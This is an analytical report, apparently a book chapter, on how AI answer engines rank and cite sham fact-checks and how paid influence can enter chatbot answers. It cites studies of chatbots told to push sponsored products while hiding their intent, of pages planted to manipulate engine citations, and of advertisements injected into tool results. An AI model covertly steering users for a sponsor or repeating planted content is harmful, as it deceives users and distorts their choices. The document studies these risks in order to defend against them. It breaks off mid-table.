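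Noctara could then take its brief to another model or to a freelance copywriter. Propagandists already do this, and OpenAI reports that the operators it investigates may use different AI models at different stages. One model's refusal will therefore often fail to prevent a misleading page. That is a weak reason to comply with requests for forged fact-checkers, since honest users lose almost nothing when a model refuses them. Developers can also act against the operators themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted influence operations, among other misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Such sharing makes it harder for an operator to start again elsewhere.

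The objection is stronger for Noctara, a real company with a partly reasonable request, and it is a reason to revise the page before considering refusal. If 100 companies make the same request and the model refuses them all, it produces no pages with the missing evidence, and most of the companies will get their original version elsewhere. If the model offers a corrected draft and 40 of them accept it, readers get 40 fairer pages. Nobody has measured how many companies would accept, but some would have included the trial from the start if anyone had pointed it out.

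## Ranking and citing pages that look authoritative

Even if one model handles Noctara's request well, companies will keep publishing one-sided articles in the format of a fact-check, and answer engines will find them. How many users see those articles depends on how the engines rank and cite pages.

### From a question to a cited answer

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that most answer engines follow. A model rewrites the user's question as search queries. A search system finds candidate pages, a ranking system scores them for relevance and credibility, and a model writes an answer from the selected passages, with links to some of the pages.

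Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed these steps from outside. Over 90 days they collected 143,249 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 651 questions about home internet in the United States. They also put the same questions to the companies' APIs, which reveal the searches ChatGPT runs. ChatGPT turned each question into about four queries, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th.

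The queries changed every time, so the pages ChatGPT cited in two runs on the same day overlapped by only 15%. Google's ranking was also a poor guide, because 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. Anyone who wants to know how chatbots answer questions about sleep supplements therefore has to ask many times, on several days. Chen and Koudas studied small, cheap models, and the chatbots people use may behave differently.

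Authority cues can affect every step, from the search query to the written answer. When a model writes its queries, it may add names from its training data. The ranking favours familiar websites, and 47% of ChatGPT's citations went to sites that the model would have named without searching. When the model writes its answer, its input includes the page's statistics, named institutions and verdict.

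The fact-check format probably helps most with retrieval. The headline is often the question a worried person would type, and the text below answers only that question. Chen and Koudas compared pages from the same website and found that engines cited a page about 15% more often for each standard deviation increase in how closely its best paragraph matched the questions. A closer match in the title added 14% across the three engines but nothing for ChatGPT, which searches with its own wording.

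### What makes a model choose one page over another

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. Each table was credited to an invented source, and the model had to say which answer was right. Models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and both over private people and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

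None of the agencies or newspapers existed, so only their names could have influenced the models. A "Sleep Evidence Institute" would probably benefit from its name too, much as the invented "EuroFacts" persuaded human readers.

Repetition overturned this ranking. When Schuster and colleagues showed models the social media table twice, under the same account name, every model shifted from the government's table towards it. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model and adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Nothing in the tables settled which was right, but most models usually chose one table's answer even when they could reply that the question had no answer.

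That experiment used plain tables to keep style out of the comparison, so it tested the claimed source, not the look of a page. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) is the largest controlled test of page features. All three authors work for Sprinklr, a marketing-software firm whose customers want citations. They gave six models pairs of product reviews that were identical except for one feature, with made-up names for every brand and publisher. Over 252,000 trials, they recorded which review the model cited first.

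The table gives the odds of citing the expected winner first. Odds of 1 mean an even chance, and odds of 5 mean a five-in-six chance.

| Difference between the two pages | GPT-5.2 | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, or off it | over 10,000 | 221 to over 10,000 |
| Listed first, or second | over 10,000 | 1,795 to over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026, or 2019 | over 10,000 | 14 to over 10,000 |
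| States a price, or none | 30 | 6 to over 10,000 |
| Confident wording, or hedged | 4.8 | 2.7 to 754 |
| Gives evidence for its claims, or none | 2.1 | 2.1 to over 10,000 |
| Neutral tone, or promotional | 2.1 | 1.3 to 362 |
| Organised sections, or dense paragraphs | 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.7 |

Confident wording and evidence helped in at least four of the six models. Layout and a neutral tone had no consistent effect. The very large odds for list position partly reflect the method, since a model that mentions its sources in order will cite the first one first. When Chen and Koudas showed models eight real sources in varying order, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. The order made no difference for Gemini's model.

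The parts of the fact-check format therefore affect a model differently. Stating the claim helps a page by keeping it on the user's topic, and the evidence helps too. The verdict helps most when it is blunt, which puts a careful, honest checker who concludes "Little evidence so far" at a disadvantage against Noctara's "False". Recency creates a similar problem, because a thorough medical review from 2019 can rank below last week's advertisement.

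Marketing advisers often tell publishers to add question-and-answer blocks, author boxes and schema.org markup, which are tags that describe a page to machines. Chen and Koudas found that, across all websites, pages with question-and-answer blocks got 18% more citations. But popular sites use these blocks more and get cited anyway. Among pages of the same website, the advantage disappeared: pages with the blocks got 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could be chance. The advantage of author boxes and markup also disappeared in this comparison.

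An earlier comparison suggests the opposite: Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found that the sites favoured by six AI search engines had more structured code and more readable text than those favoured by Google and Bing. Other differences between the sites could also explain this, so the controlled test and the within-site comparison are stronger evidence about layout.

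The evidence on publishers' names is mixed as well. In Chen and Koudas's experiments, revealing the names changed product rankings only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as repeating the same prompt did. Schuster and colleagues may have found stronger effects because their two sources contradicted each other and the model had no other way to choose between them. If so, the claimed source matters most on disputed questions, which are the ones people take to a fact-checker.

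Developers worried about sham fact-checks should give more weight to the name on the page than to verdict stamps and tidy headings.

### Lookalike newspapers in election answers

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven chatbots questions about elections and published the results in *Politico* in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer told the user that a site it cited was partisan. In about 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

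ChatGPT cited such sites in 71% of its answers and Grok in 29%, with the other five in between. Each chatbot gave about 24 answers, so the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but smaller gaps could be chance. The questions were about races that twelve known sites were covering, so ordinary voters probably see these sites less often than the headline figure suggests. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it gains if people worry about chatbots' sources.

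Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a close race for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a company can keep such pages out of its answers.

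NPR could not find out who ran the network, but looking at what the sites published was more useful. The Kalamazoo Beacon had carried 16 stories, all about one candidate, Sean McCann. A model could have seen this on the site's front page and reported it without knowing who owned the site.

Chatbots did much better with foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions to six chatbots, based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran that NewsGuard supplied. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results. NPR counted search results as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links, and Bing's summaries failed most of the time.

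The difference may lie in what else is online. NewsGuard had already fact-checked each foreign story, and a chatbot that searches the web can find those fact-checks. A flattering article about a candidate's plan for affordable housing may contain nothing false, so nobody publishes a rebuttal. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when reliable sources are scarce. Noctara's article is more like the Beacon's stories than Russian propaganda, because its facts are true and no fact-checker has examined it.

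### Planted pages and a false investigation

Someone who wants an AI engine to repeat a claim can also choose a subject that no other pages cover. Liu and colleagues invented a concept and published articles about it on platforms that AI engines often cite. Eight of the ten engines they monitored cited the articles within seven days. Of the 22 platforms they tried, 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

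The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. On subjects with little competition, a single article on a favoured platform outperformed over 20 articles on others, while 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. Liu and colleagues also paid $14 to a marketing service, which published 13 posts about another invented topic in 28 minutes. One engine cited one of them within the hour.

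Spending $14 might be enough to change what chatbots say about a narrow question, such as whether one new ingredient causes withdrawal symptoms, because the manufacturer may have written the only pages on it. These results do not show that $14 would change what chatbots say about sleep supplements in general, a topic with hundreds of competing pages.

*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) came closest to testing a sham fact-check on AI systems. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking how AI products describe a brand. He invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, gave it a website with a list of official answers, and then published three false accounts of the company that contradicted one another. One of them, an "investigation" on the blogging site Medium, debunked the silliest claims in the other two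 and then added new false ones, including an invented founder and a warehouse in Portland.

Five of the eight AI products repeated the investigation's version instead of the company's own. Gemini correctly told a user that the workshop in "Nova City" was fictional, but wrongly added that the company was based in Portland. Two versions of ChatGPT, by contrast, cited the official answers in 84% of their replies. Claude never found any of the pages and kept saying that the brand did not exist.

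Makosiewicz thinks the investigation worked because exposing some lies made it look like journalism. Roger Montti offers a simpler explanation in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. Of the 56 questions, 49 were leading, such as one asking for the defect rate of a glass paperweight. The official site mostly declined to give details, while the false pages supplied names and numbers, so only the false pages answered the questions. Montti also argues that an invented brand has no history that an engine could use to recognise its official site.

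His objection to the questions is strong. Makosiewicz did not test a version of the investigation that gave the same details without the debunking, so the experiment cannot show that the debunking helped. But people do ask leading questions, and a company that refuses to discuss withdrawal symptoms leaves other people to answer them.

### What a format is worth once anyone can copy it

A format is evidence of reliability only if reliable publishers use it more often than unreliable ones do. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often each group uses it.

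Suppose 100 of 200 pages are reliable, and 60% of those use the verification format because their purpose is to check claims. Suppose only 6% of the unreliable pages use it, because imitating it takes effort. The format then appears on 60 reliable pages and 6 unreliable ones, so a model using only the format can assign a 91% probability that a page in that format is reliable (60 out of 66).

Now suppose AI writing makes imitation so easy that half of the unreliable pages adopt the format. The format then appears on 60 reliable pages and 50 unreliable ones, so the model's confidence in a page that uses it should fall to 55% (60 out of 110). The honest checkers have not changed, but their format is now almost no evidence that a page is reliable. If only one page in five was reliable overall, as might be true for questions about supplements, the same change would cut the model's confidence from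 71% to 23%.

The real web shows signs of moving in this direction. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, ran 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through four answer engines, and a detection tool judged about 16% of the cited sources to be AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate, so this is not a count of unreliable pages, but it does show that engines already cite a good deal of text that took little effort to write.

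Knowing who gains from the answer would still help. Suppose publishers with a stake in the answer produce 10% of the reliable pages and 50% of the unreliable ones, whatever format they use. Of the 110 pages in the format, 31 come from these publishers, and only 6 of those are reliable (19%). Of the other 79, 54 are reliable (68%). A model that checks for a stake can therefore judge reliability much better than one that looks only at the format, provided the publishers have not hidden their interest.

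### Judging the publisher before the format

An answer engine can put this into practice in four steps:

1. Find out who wrote and paid for the page, and whether they gain from the answer. The owner of the website may be somebody else.
2. If the page carries a sponsorship label, repeat it in the answer, next to the claim that rests on the page.
3. Look for a source without a stake and for evidence against the page's conclusion. Count pages that copy one another as a single source.
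4. If there is no such source, tell the user.

Some chatbots already do parts of this. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT identified both the interested party and the missing evidence, replying that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and had not been publicly audited.

An engine can easily lose the sponsor label before the model writes anything. The simulated search in Vishwakarma and colleagues' test gave each model a title, a web address and the page's text. If a real engine does the same but uses only the body of the article as the text, a line such as "Presented by Noctara" above the headline disappears. Developers could add a sponsor field so that the model does not have to find the line in the text.

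Engines also make mistakes with good sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split Google's AI summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. The summaries cited more credible sites than those on the first page of ordinary results, but the quality of a source had little to do with whether the summary reported it correctly. An engine therefore has to choose good pages and check its finished answer against them.

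An answer should also put doubts about a claim next to the claim. Meta AI told NPR's testers that a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did it add that it could find no official confirmation. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have seen a false story attributed to a respected magazine. Sponsorship should likewise appear in the sentence that reports the claim.

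For a price or a list of ingredients, though, the seller is usually the best source. Chen and Koudas found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations on home internet went to the providers' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. In a broader sample of commercial questions, *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) puts the share of brand-controlled pages at 39% for ChatGPT and 14% for Gemini. Such citations make sense for "What does the basic plan cost?" but much less for "Is this provider reliable?". An engine could apply a stricter standard to sources with a stake in the answer when the question concerns safety, quality or blame.

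### Tags that describe a page to machines

This would be easier for engines if pages carried machine-readable labels of what they were. ClaimReview, the tagging scheme for fact-checks, was meant to provide such labels, but publishers have had much less reason to add the tags since Google stopped showing verdicts in its search results. The tags do not seem to increase citations either. In Chen and Koudas's data, Schema.org markup in general brought no gain within a website, although they did not look at ClaimReview separately.

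The deeper problem is that publishers write their own tags. The Kalamazoo Beacon tags its pages as "news articles", and Noctara could just as easily tag its advertisement as a fact-check. An engine should accept the ClaimReview tag only from publishers that somebody else has vetted, such as the IFCN's signatories. The engine could then use the tag to identify who made a claim and who checked it, and to detect when a company appears to have written the claim it refutes.

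Since 2019 Google has asked publishers to mark paid links with the value "sponsored" in the page's code. When this tag appears, it is more trustworthy than ClaimReview, because hardly anyone would falsely admit to being paid. Its absence shows little, since a publisher can leave it out. The tag also applies only to links, so if Noctara's article doesn't link to the company's shop, there is nothing to mark. A model that receives only the text would not see the tag at all. A similar tag for whole articles, identifying who paid for them, would be more useful to an answer engine.

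### The cost to small publishers

Rules about trustworthy publishers tend to help those that are already well known. The models behind the engines favour such publishers even without a rule: Chen and Koudas found a preference for familiar websites, and Schuster and colleagues found one for large newspapers. Schuster and colleagues warn that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible than the official view that drowns them out. Preferring government sources is especially risky where a state runs its own imitation fact-checkers.

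Zhang and colleagues found that AI search engines favoured less popular sites than Google and Bing did, and that 37% of the domains in their data appeared only in the AI engines' results. AI search may so far have spread attention more widely than ordinary search, and a strict list of approved publishers could undo that.

A well-known host is also weak protection against native advertising. Noctara's article appears on a real newspaper's site, so a rule that favours newspapers would rank it higher. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem on blogging platforms, where an engine treats the platform's domain as trustworthy even though anyone can open an account and post.

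Ranking pages by whether the publisher gains from the answer hurts small publishers less than ranking them by fame. A pharmacist's personal blog with no products to sell would do well under this approach, even if the pharmacist is unknown. Writers who must stay anonymous are still at a disadvantage, because their stake in the answer cannot be checked. An engine can treat their pages as leads and look for the documents behind them, which gives an anonymous employee who posts a company's internal memo some chance of being heard.

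### The chatbot that finds Noctara's page

If a user asks a chatbot, "Can you get hooked on sleep supplements?", the model might search for "sleep supplement dependence" and "sleep supplement withdrawal 2026". Noctara's article is relevant, recent and confidently written, and it cites real trials. If it ranks first, the figures for ChatGPT suggest a better than 40% chance that it will be cited. Noctara could raise that chance by paying a dozen other sites to run the same text.

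The chatbot should notice the line "Presented by Noctara", look up the company and learn that it sells the product. It should treat the dozen copies as one source. Then it should search for "withdrawal" together with "trial" or "systematic review", words that nothing in the article suggests. If it finds a medical review, it can rely on that and need not mention Noctara.

If the search finds only the trial that Noctara left out, a fair answer might read: "Most trials found no withdrawal symptoms, but one did. The article that collects the favourable trials is sponsored by Noctara, which sells these supplements, and I found no independent review." The chatbot writes "sponsored by" because it cannot tell from the label whether Noctara wrote the article or only paid for it. It leaves out Noctara's verdict, "False", because it has not established that itself.

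The developer can do more than the model can in a single conversation. Chen and Koudas's figures imply that moving a page from first place to somewhere between 11th and 20th cuts its chance of being cited from 44% to 3.5%. An engine could move sponsored articles down whenever the question is about the safety of the sponsor's products. The articles would still be available when a user asks what Noctara says, or when they cite a trial that no other page mentions. Some useful company pages would also move down, and a newspaper that labels its paid articles honestly would lose more traffic than one that hides the payment. To avoid rewarding concealment, the engine would have to demote unlabelled paid articles at least as far when it finds them.

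## Disclosing paid influence inside an AI answer

So far Noctara has paid only a newspaper, whose article reached the chatbot's answer because the model happened to find it. Noctara could also pay the chatbot's operator, either for an advertisement in a box below the answer or for the answer itself to favour its pills.

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, call these static and generative advertising. A static advertisement is fixed content that looks the same to everyone, and the answer above it would read the same without it. In generative advertising, the model writes its answer partly from the sponsor's material, so the payment changes the answer. A chatbot might recommend the sponsor's product to someone who asks for advice, mention it in passing, or favour the sponsor's documents as sources. Noctara would benefit from the last of these, because its article could shape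 an answer about dependence that never mentions its pills.

### Why a paid answer has no edge

A publisher can label an advertising box because it has a border and everything inside it comes from the advertiser. Payment for an AI answer may affect half a sentence, the order of two trials or how favourable an adjective is. It may also affect what the model leaves out, and an omission leaves no text to label.

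Users are unlikely to notice a drop in quality. *Ads that Talk Back*, a 2024 study, found that prompting models to include advertisements in their replies lowered scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks.

A regulator can keep a copy of a newspaper advertisement and check its claims, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so the regulator may never see an offending answer again. Developers train models partly on users' reactions to earlier answers. Wu and Bao warn that if paid answers enter that data unmarked, a model may go on favouring the sponsor after the contract ends.

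One proposed remedy is to record which source contributed to each word of an answer, so that an operator could mark the words that came from a sponsor. This would catch a slogan pasted into an answer, but it would miss a model that follows instructions to describe the sponsor's rivals without enthusiasm, because no sponsor's text went into those descriptions. In the largest experiment on paid steering by chatbots, lukewarm descriptions of rivals seem to have accounted for much of the effect.

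### Two thousand readers choose a book

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Princeton researchers Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 priced between $2.99 and $10. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books on display as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

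There were five groups:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, without a label.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Active persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never to reveal that it was sponsored.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.
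- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion, and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

Each participant in the chat groups talked to one of five randomly assigned models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. At the end, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books.

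| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly detected the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot changed the rate by only 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. The rate more than doubled when the chatbot was told to sell, and the five models did not differ significantly. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive, but fewer than one in ten participants could then identify the promotion.

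Salvi and colleagues also found that with active persuasion, descriptions of sponsored books ran 67 words longer on average and used superlatives or emotional language far more often. The language was also less analytical, unlike the fact-heavy style that worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations. Outright false claims were rare. The best predictors of a sale were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused the sales, but the finding suggests that buyers should worry as much about what a chatbot says of the alternatives as about its praise for the sponsored product.

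Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between groups, so people persuaded by the chatbot seemed to value their choice as much as the others did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by about 1 point in the search group.

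### Whether the labels failed

According to the study's abstract, "Sponsored" labels do not significantly reduce persuasion. This is true, but it does not show that labels have no effect.

The labelled group chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than the group with active persuasion and no label. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary from sample to sample, is 3.5 points. The 95% interval runs from a 12.6-point drop to a 1.1-point rise. A stricter interval, which allows for the ten comparisons the researchers made, runs from a 15.2-point drop to a 3.8-point rise.

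With about 400 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. If the labels' true effect is to reduce sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a study of this size would find a significant effect only about 37% of the time, even without the stricter correction. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 1,200 people per group.

The labels did not solve the problem. Active persuasion raised the rate 34 points above the rate with chat placement. A 5.7-point drop removes about a sixth of that increase, and a 12.6-point drop would remove just over a third. The labelled group still chose sponsored books 28.6 points more often than the chat-placement group, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

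The 35.1% detection rate measures how many people judged the chatbot's advice to be slanted, and the share who saw the label was probably higher. The survey asked whether participants had noticed any bias in the recommendations, and only those who said yes went on to name the books. Someone who saw every label but thought the advice was fair would count as having detected nothing. In the labelled group, 40% reported bias, and they were right about 87% of the books they named.

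The comparison is also weaker because the researchers tested the unlabelled persuasion in January 2026 and the labelled version in February. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment would normally even out.

A reader steered to the wrong book also loses very little, especially since the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites. People choosing a medicine might check more carefully, or they might rely more on an adviser who sounds expert. Participants had only one chatbot, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. A real customer could ask a rival chatbot with different sponsors, or none. On the other hand, a real advertiser would pay to reach the people most likely to buy, while this experiment chose its sponsored books at random.

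Users may be able to defend themselves by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits another team's test, in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. A request of thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table gives every option the same columns, which leaves less room to praise one and neglect the rest. A table would not help if the sponsor had paid to have a rival or a trial left out.

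### Where chatbots put advertisements now

The largest operators say that they sell advertising space, not influence over the answer. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October they had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). In its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says that adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see labelled advertisements below the response. It is also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT makes an image.

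*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which summarises the operators' documentation, reports that Google's advertisements can appear above, below and, in some countries, within its AI Overviews. They come from the same auctions as ordinary search advertisements. Microsoft's documentation describes the advertisements in its Copilot assistant as separate from the unpaid response. According to a blog post by Chris Ungureanu, Microsoft uses a sponsored line to lead from the answer into the advertisement. This line could weaken the separation by making the advertisement read like the answer's next paragraph.

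Noctara can buy ChatGPT advertisements through a self-service site and pay per click, an option OpenAI introduced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Noctara writes the title and text, chooses the linked page, and suggests which kinds of conversation the advertisement should appear in. A separate language model reads the user's conversation and picks candidate advertisements, whose ranking depends on relevance and advertisers' bids.

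Noctara's advertisement should not appear under "Can you get hooked on sleep supplements?", because OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. Health companies that meet its criteria may still advertise elsewhere, so the advertisement might appear under a question about blackout curtains. OpenAI's system has to classify ambiguous messages such as "I keep waking at three", which could be about health or about the bedroom.

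Suppose the advertisement is headed "Fact check: Do sleep supplements cause dependence?" and links to the newspaper article. The advertisement is clearly labelled in ChatGPT, but the article is labelled only "Presented by Noctara". Before accepting an advertisement, OpenAI could check that the linked page discloses the payment as clearly as the advertisement does.

Two newer products are harder to confine to a labelled box. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of one of them, Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an advertisement talk to an agent that the business sponsors. The click marks where this conversation starts, but everything after it is paid persuasion by a chatbot under a label, much as in the labelled group of the book experiment. The important differences are that the user chose to start the conversation and can go back to ChatGPT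 for a second opinion.

The other route bypasses the operator's advertising system. Many chatbots use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined tools at more than 100,000 addresses and measured the advertisements that some of them place in the results they return to the model. If Noctara pays the maker of a pharmacy-search tool to include its slogan, the model receives the slogan as data and may repeat it to the user as a finding. The sponsor field suggested earlier for web pages would help here too, if the tool's maker fills it in honestly.

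### What answer independence covers

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's central promise is "answer independence", meaning that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The company says it optimises those answers for what is most helpful to the user. Its help page adds that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement below its answer.

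There is one exception, which the user controls. Someone who selects "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad shares the ad with the model, and later conversations may draw on that exchange if the user lets ChatGPT refer to past chats. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence these responses either, but the model's input then includes the advertiser's words.

The promise covers only payments for advertising. It does not stop ChatGPT from retrieving Noctara's newspaper article and repeating its verdict, because Noctara paid the newspaper, not OpenAI, for the article. A user could therefore see both an answer that is based on Noctara's selection of trials and a Noctara advertisement without OpenAI breaking its promise.

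### Checking the promise from outside

Emma Lurie and three colleagues ran 91 simulated accounts through more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they found the advertisements clearly separate from the answers. AI Beat (2026) describes an analysis of the data ChatGPT sends to a browser, in which advertisements arrived in the same stream as the answer but as separate objects. These independent findings support OpenAI's account of the box, but they cannot show that the answer would have been the same if nobody had advertised.

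Asking ChatGPT about its advertisements doesn't show whether they influence its answers, since it normally cannot see them. Comparing free accounts with paid ones is little better, because any bias that entered the model during training could affect both. The Star-Telegram reported slightly better evidence from one marketing firm's searches for baby carriers. ChatGPT's answers consistently recommended Ergobaby, which had bought no advertising, while the advertisements came from L.L. Bean and a sporting goods store. This is consistent with the answers being independent of advertising, but it is only one product, and a well-known brand might top the list even if advertisers got a small boost.

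A proper test could have a company buy ad placements in randomly chosen weeks, while researchers ask ChatGPT the same product questions every week and count how often it recommends the company. If it normally recommends the company in 10% of answers, detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,800 answers from weeks with the advertising and as many from weeks without it. It would probably take more, because answers from the same week may resemble one another. Lurie and colleagues' audit was many times larger than this.

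Such a test would catch a boost that starts and stops with the payments, but not a model that favoured all large advertisers because of its training. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that without access to training data, users cannot tell whether OpenAI has subtly tilted responses towards a product. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of the instructions that operators give their models. An auditor would need those instructions, records of what the model read before it answered, and an account of how the company filters advertising out of its training data.

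A public promise also gives regulators grounds to act if the company breaks it. If OpenAI sold influence over answers while denying it, the denial could itself be a deceptive practice under the FTC Act.

### Free access and what it costs

The case for advertising in ChatGPT is that the service needs funding. Hundreds of millions of people use it, and most of them would lose a good deal if the free version became slow or disappeared. OpenAI says that advertisements fund higher limits and better models for people who do not subscribe. Free users can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that most consumers will tolerate advertisements in return for free access, though its panellists were wary of anything that blurs helpful information with paid promotion.

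OpenAI also reported in March 2026 that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is reassuring about the ad box, but trust is a poor test of hidden influence, because participants in the book experiment who faced active persuasion rated the chatbot as highly as those who got neutral descriptions.

Critics doubt that the labelled box will last. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* recalls an early paper in which Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Google now earns most of its revenue from advertising. The NYU centre doubts that advertisers will be content with a labelled box when ChatGPT's strength is personal conversation. Sponsors would presumably pay a good deal to have a chatbot argue for their products. In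 the book experiment, the sponsored book won 27% of the time when the chatbot merely listed it first and 61% when the chatbot argued for it.

Free access is a good argument for labelled boxes but a much weaker one for paid answers, because free users would get worse advice in exchange for the service. They may also be the people whom worse advice would harm most. In Lurie and colleagues' audit, each extra $1,000 of household income in an account's simulated neighbourhood was associated with 2% lower odds of seeing an advertisement. At that rate, an account in a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have little more than a third of the odds. The audit did not establish the cause, and it did not find that OpenAI targets poorer people.

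The experiment also suggests how an operator can keep access free without selling influence over answers. In the chat-placement group, the model was instructed to ignore which books were sponsored, and it described them no differently from the rest. Participants then chose sponsored books about as often as they did on a search page. Keeping payment out of the model's instructions and sources therefore did far more to prevent steering than adding a label when the model was instructed to sell. An operator that does sell influence over answers has to tell users what it has instructed the model to promote, and for whom, because a "Sponsored" label beside a product does not cover what the model says about everything else.

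## Choosing what a label on AI output should say

A label has room for only a few words. It can state that AI made the content, that the content may mislead, who is behind it, or what it is meant to achieve. Lawmakers writing rules for AI have mostly chosen identity disclosure, a notice that content or a conversation partner is AI. An intent disclosure tells the audience what a message or chatbot is meant to make them believe or do, and on whose behalf. An experiment from the summer of 2026 compared the two.

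### One chatbot, three notices

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recruited 1,500 British adults in the last week of July. Each person rated one policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The 60 policies and the chatbot's instructions came from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion. The instructions told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants learned that a campaign for the policy was contacting them.

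Chance decided which notice they saw:

- **No notice:** an ordinary chat window.
- **AI label:** a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, explaining that the partner was a chatbot and not a person. It stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.
- **AI label and purpose:** the same card, with the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". It also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, its order to conceal its goal, and the text of its instructions.

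The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it could not adapt.

| | No notice | AI label | AI label and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
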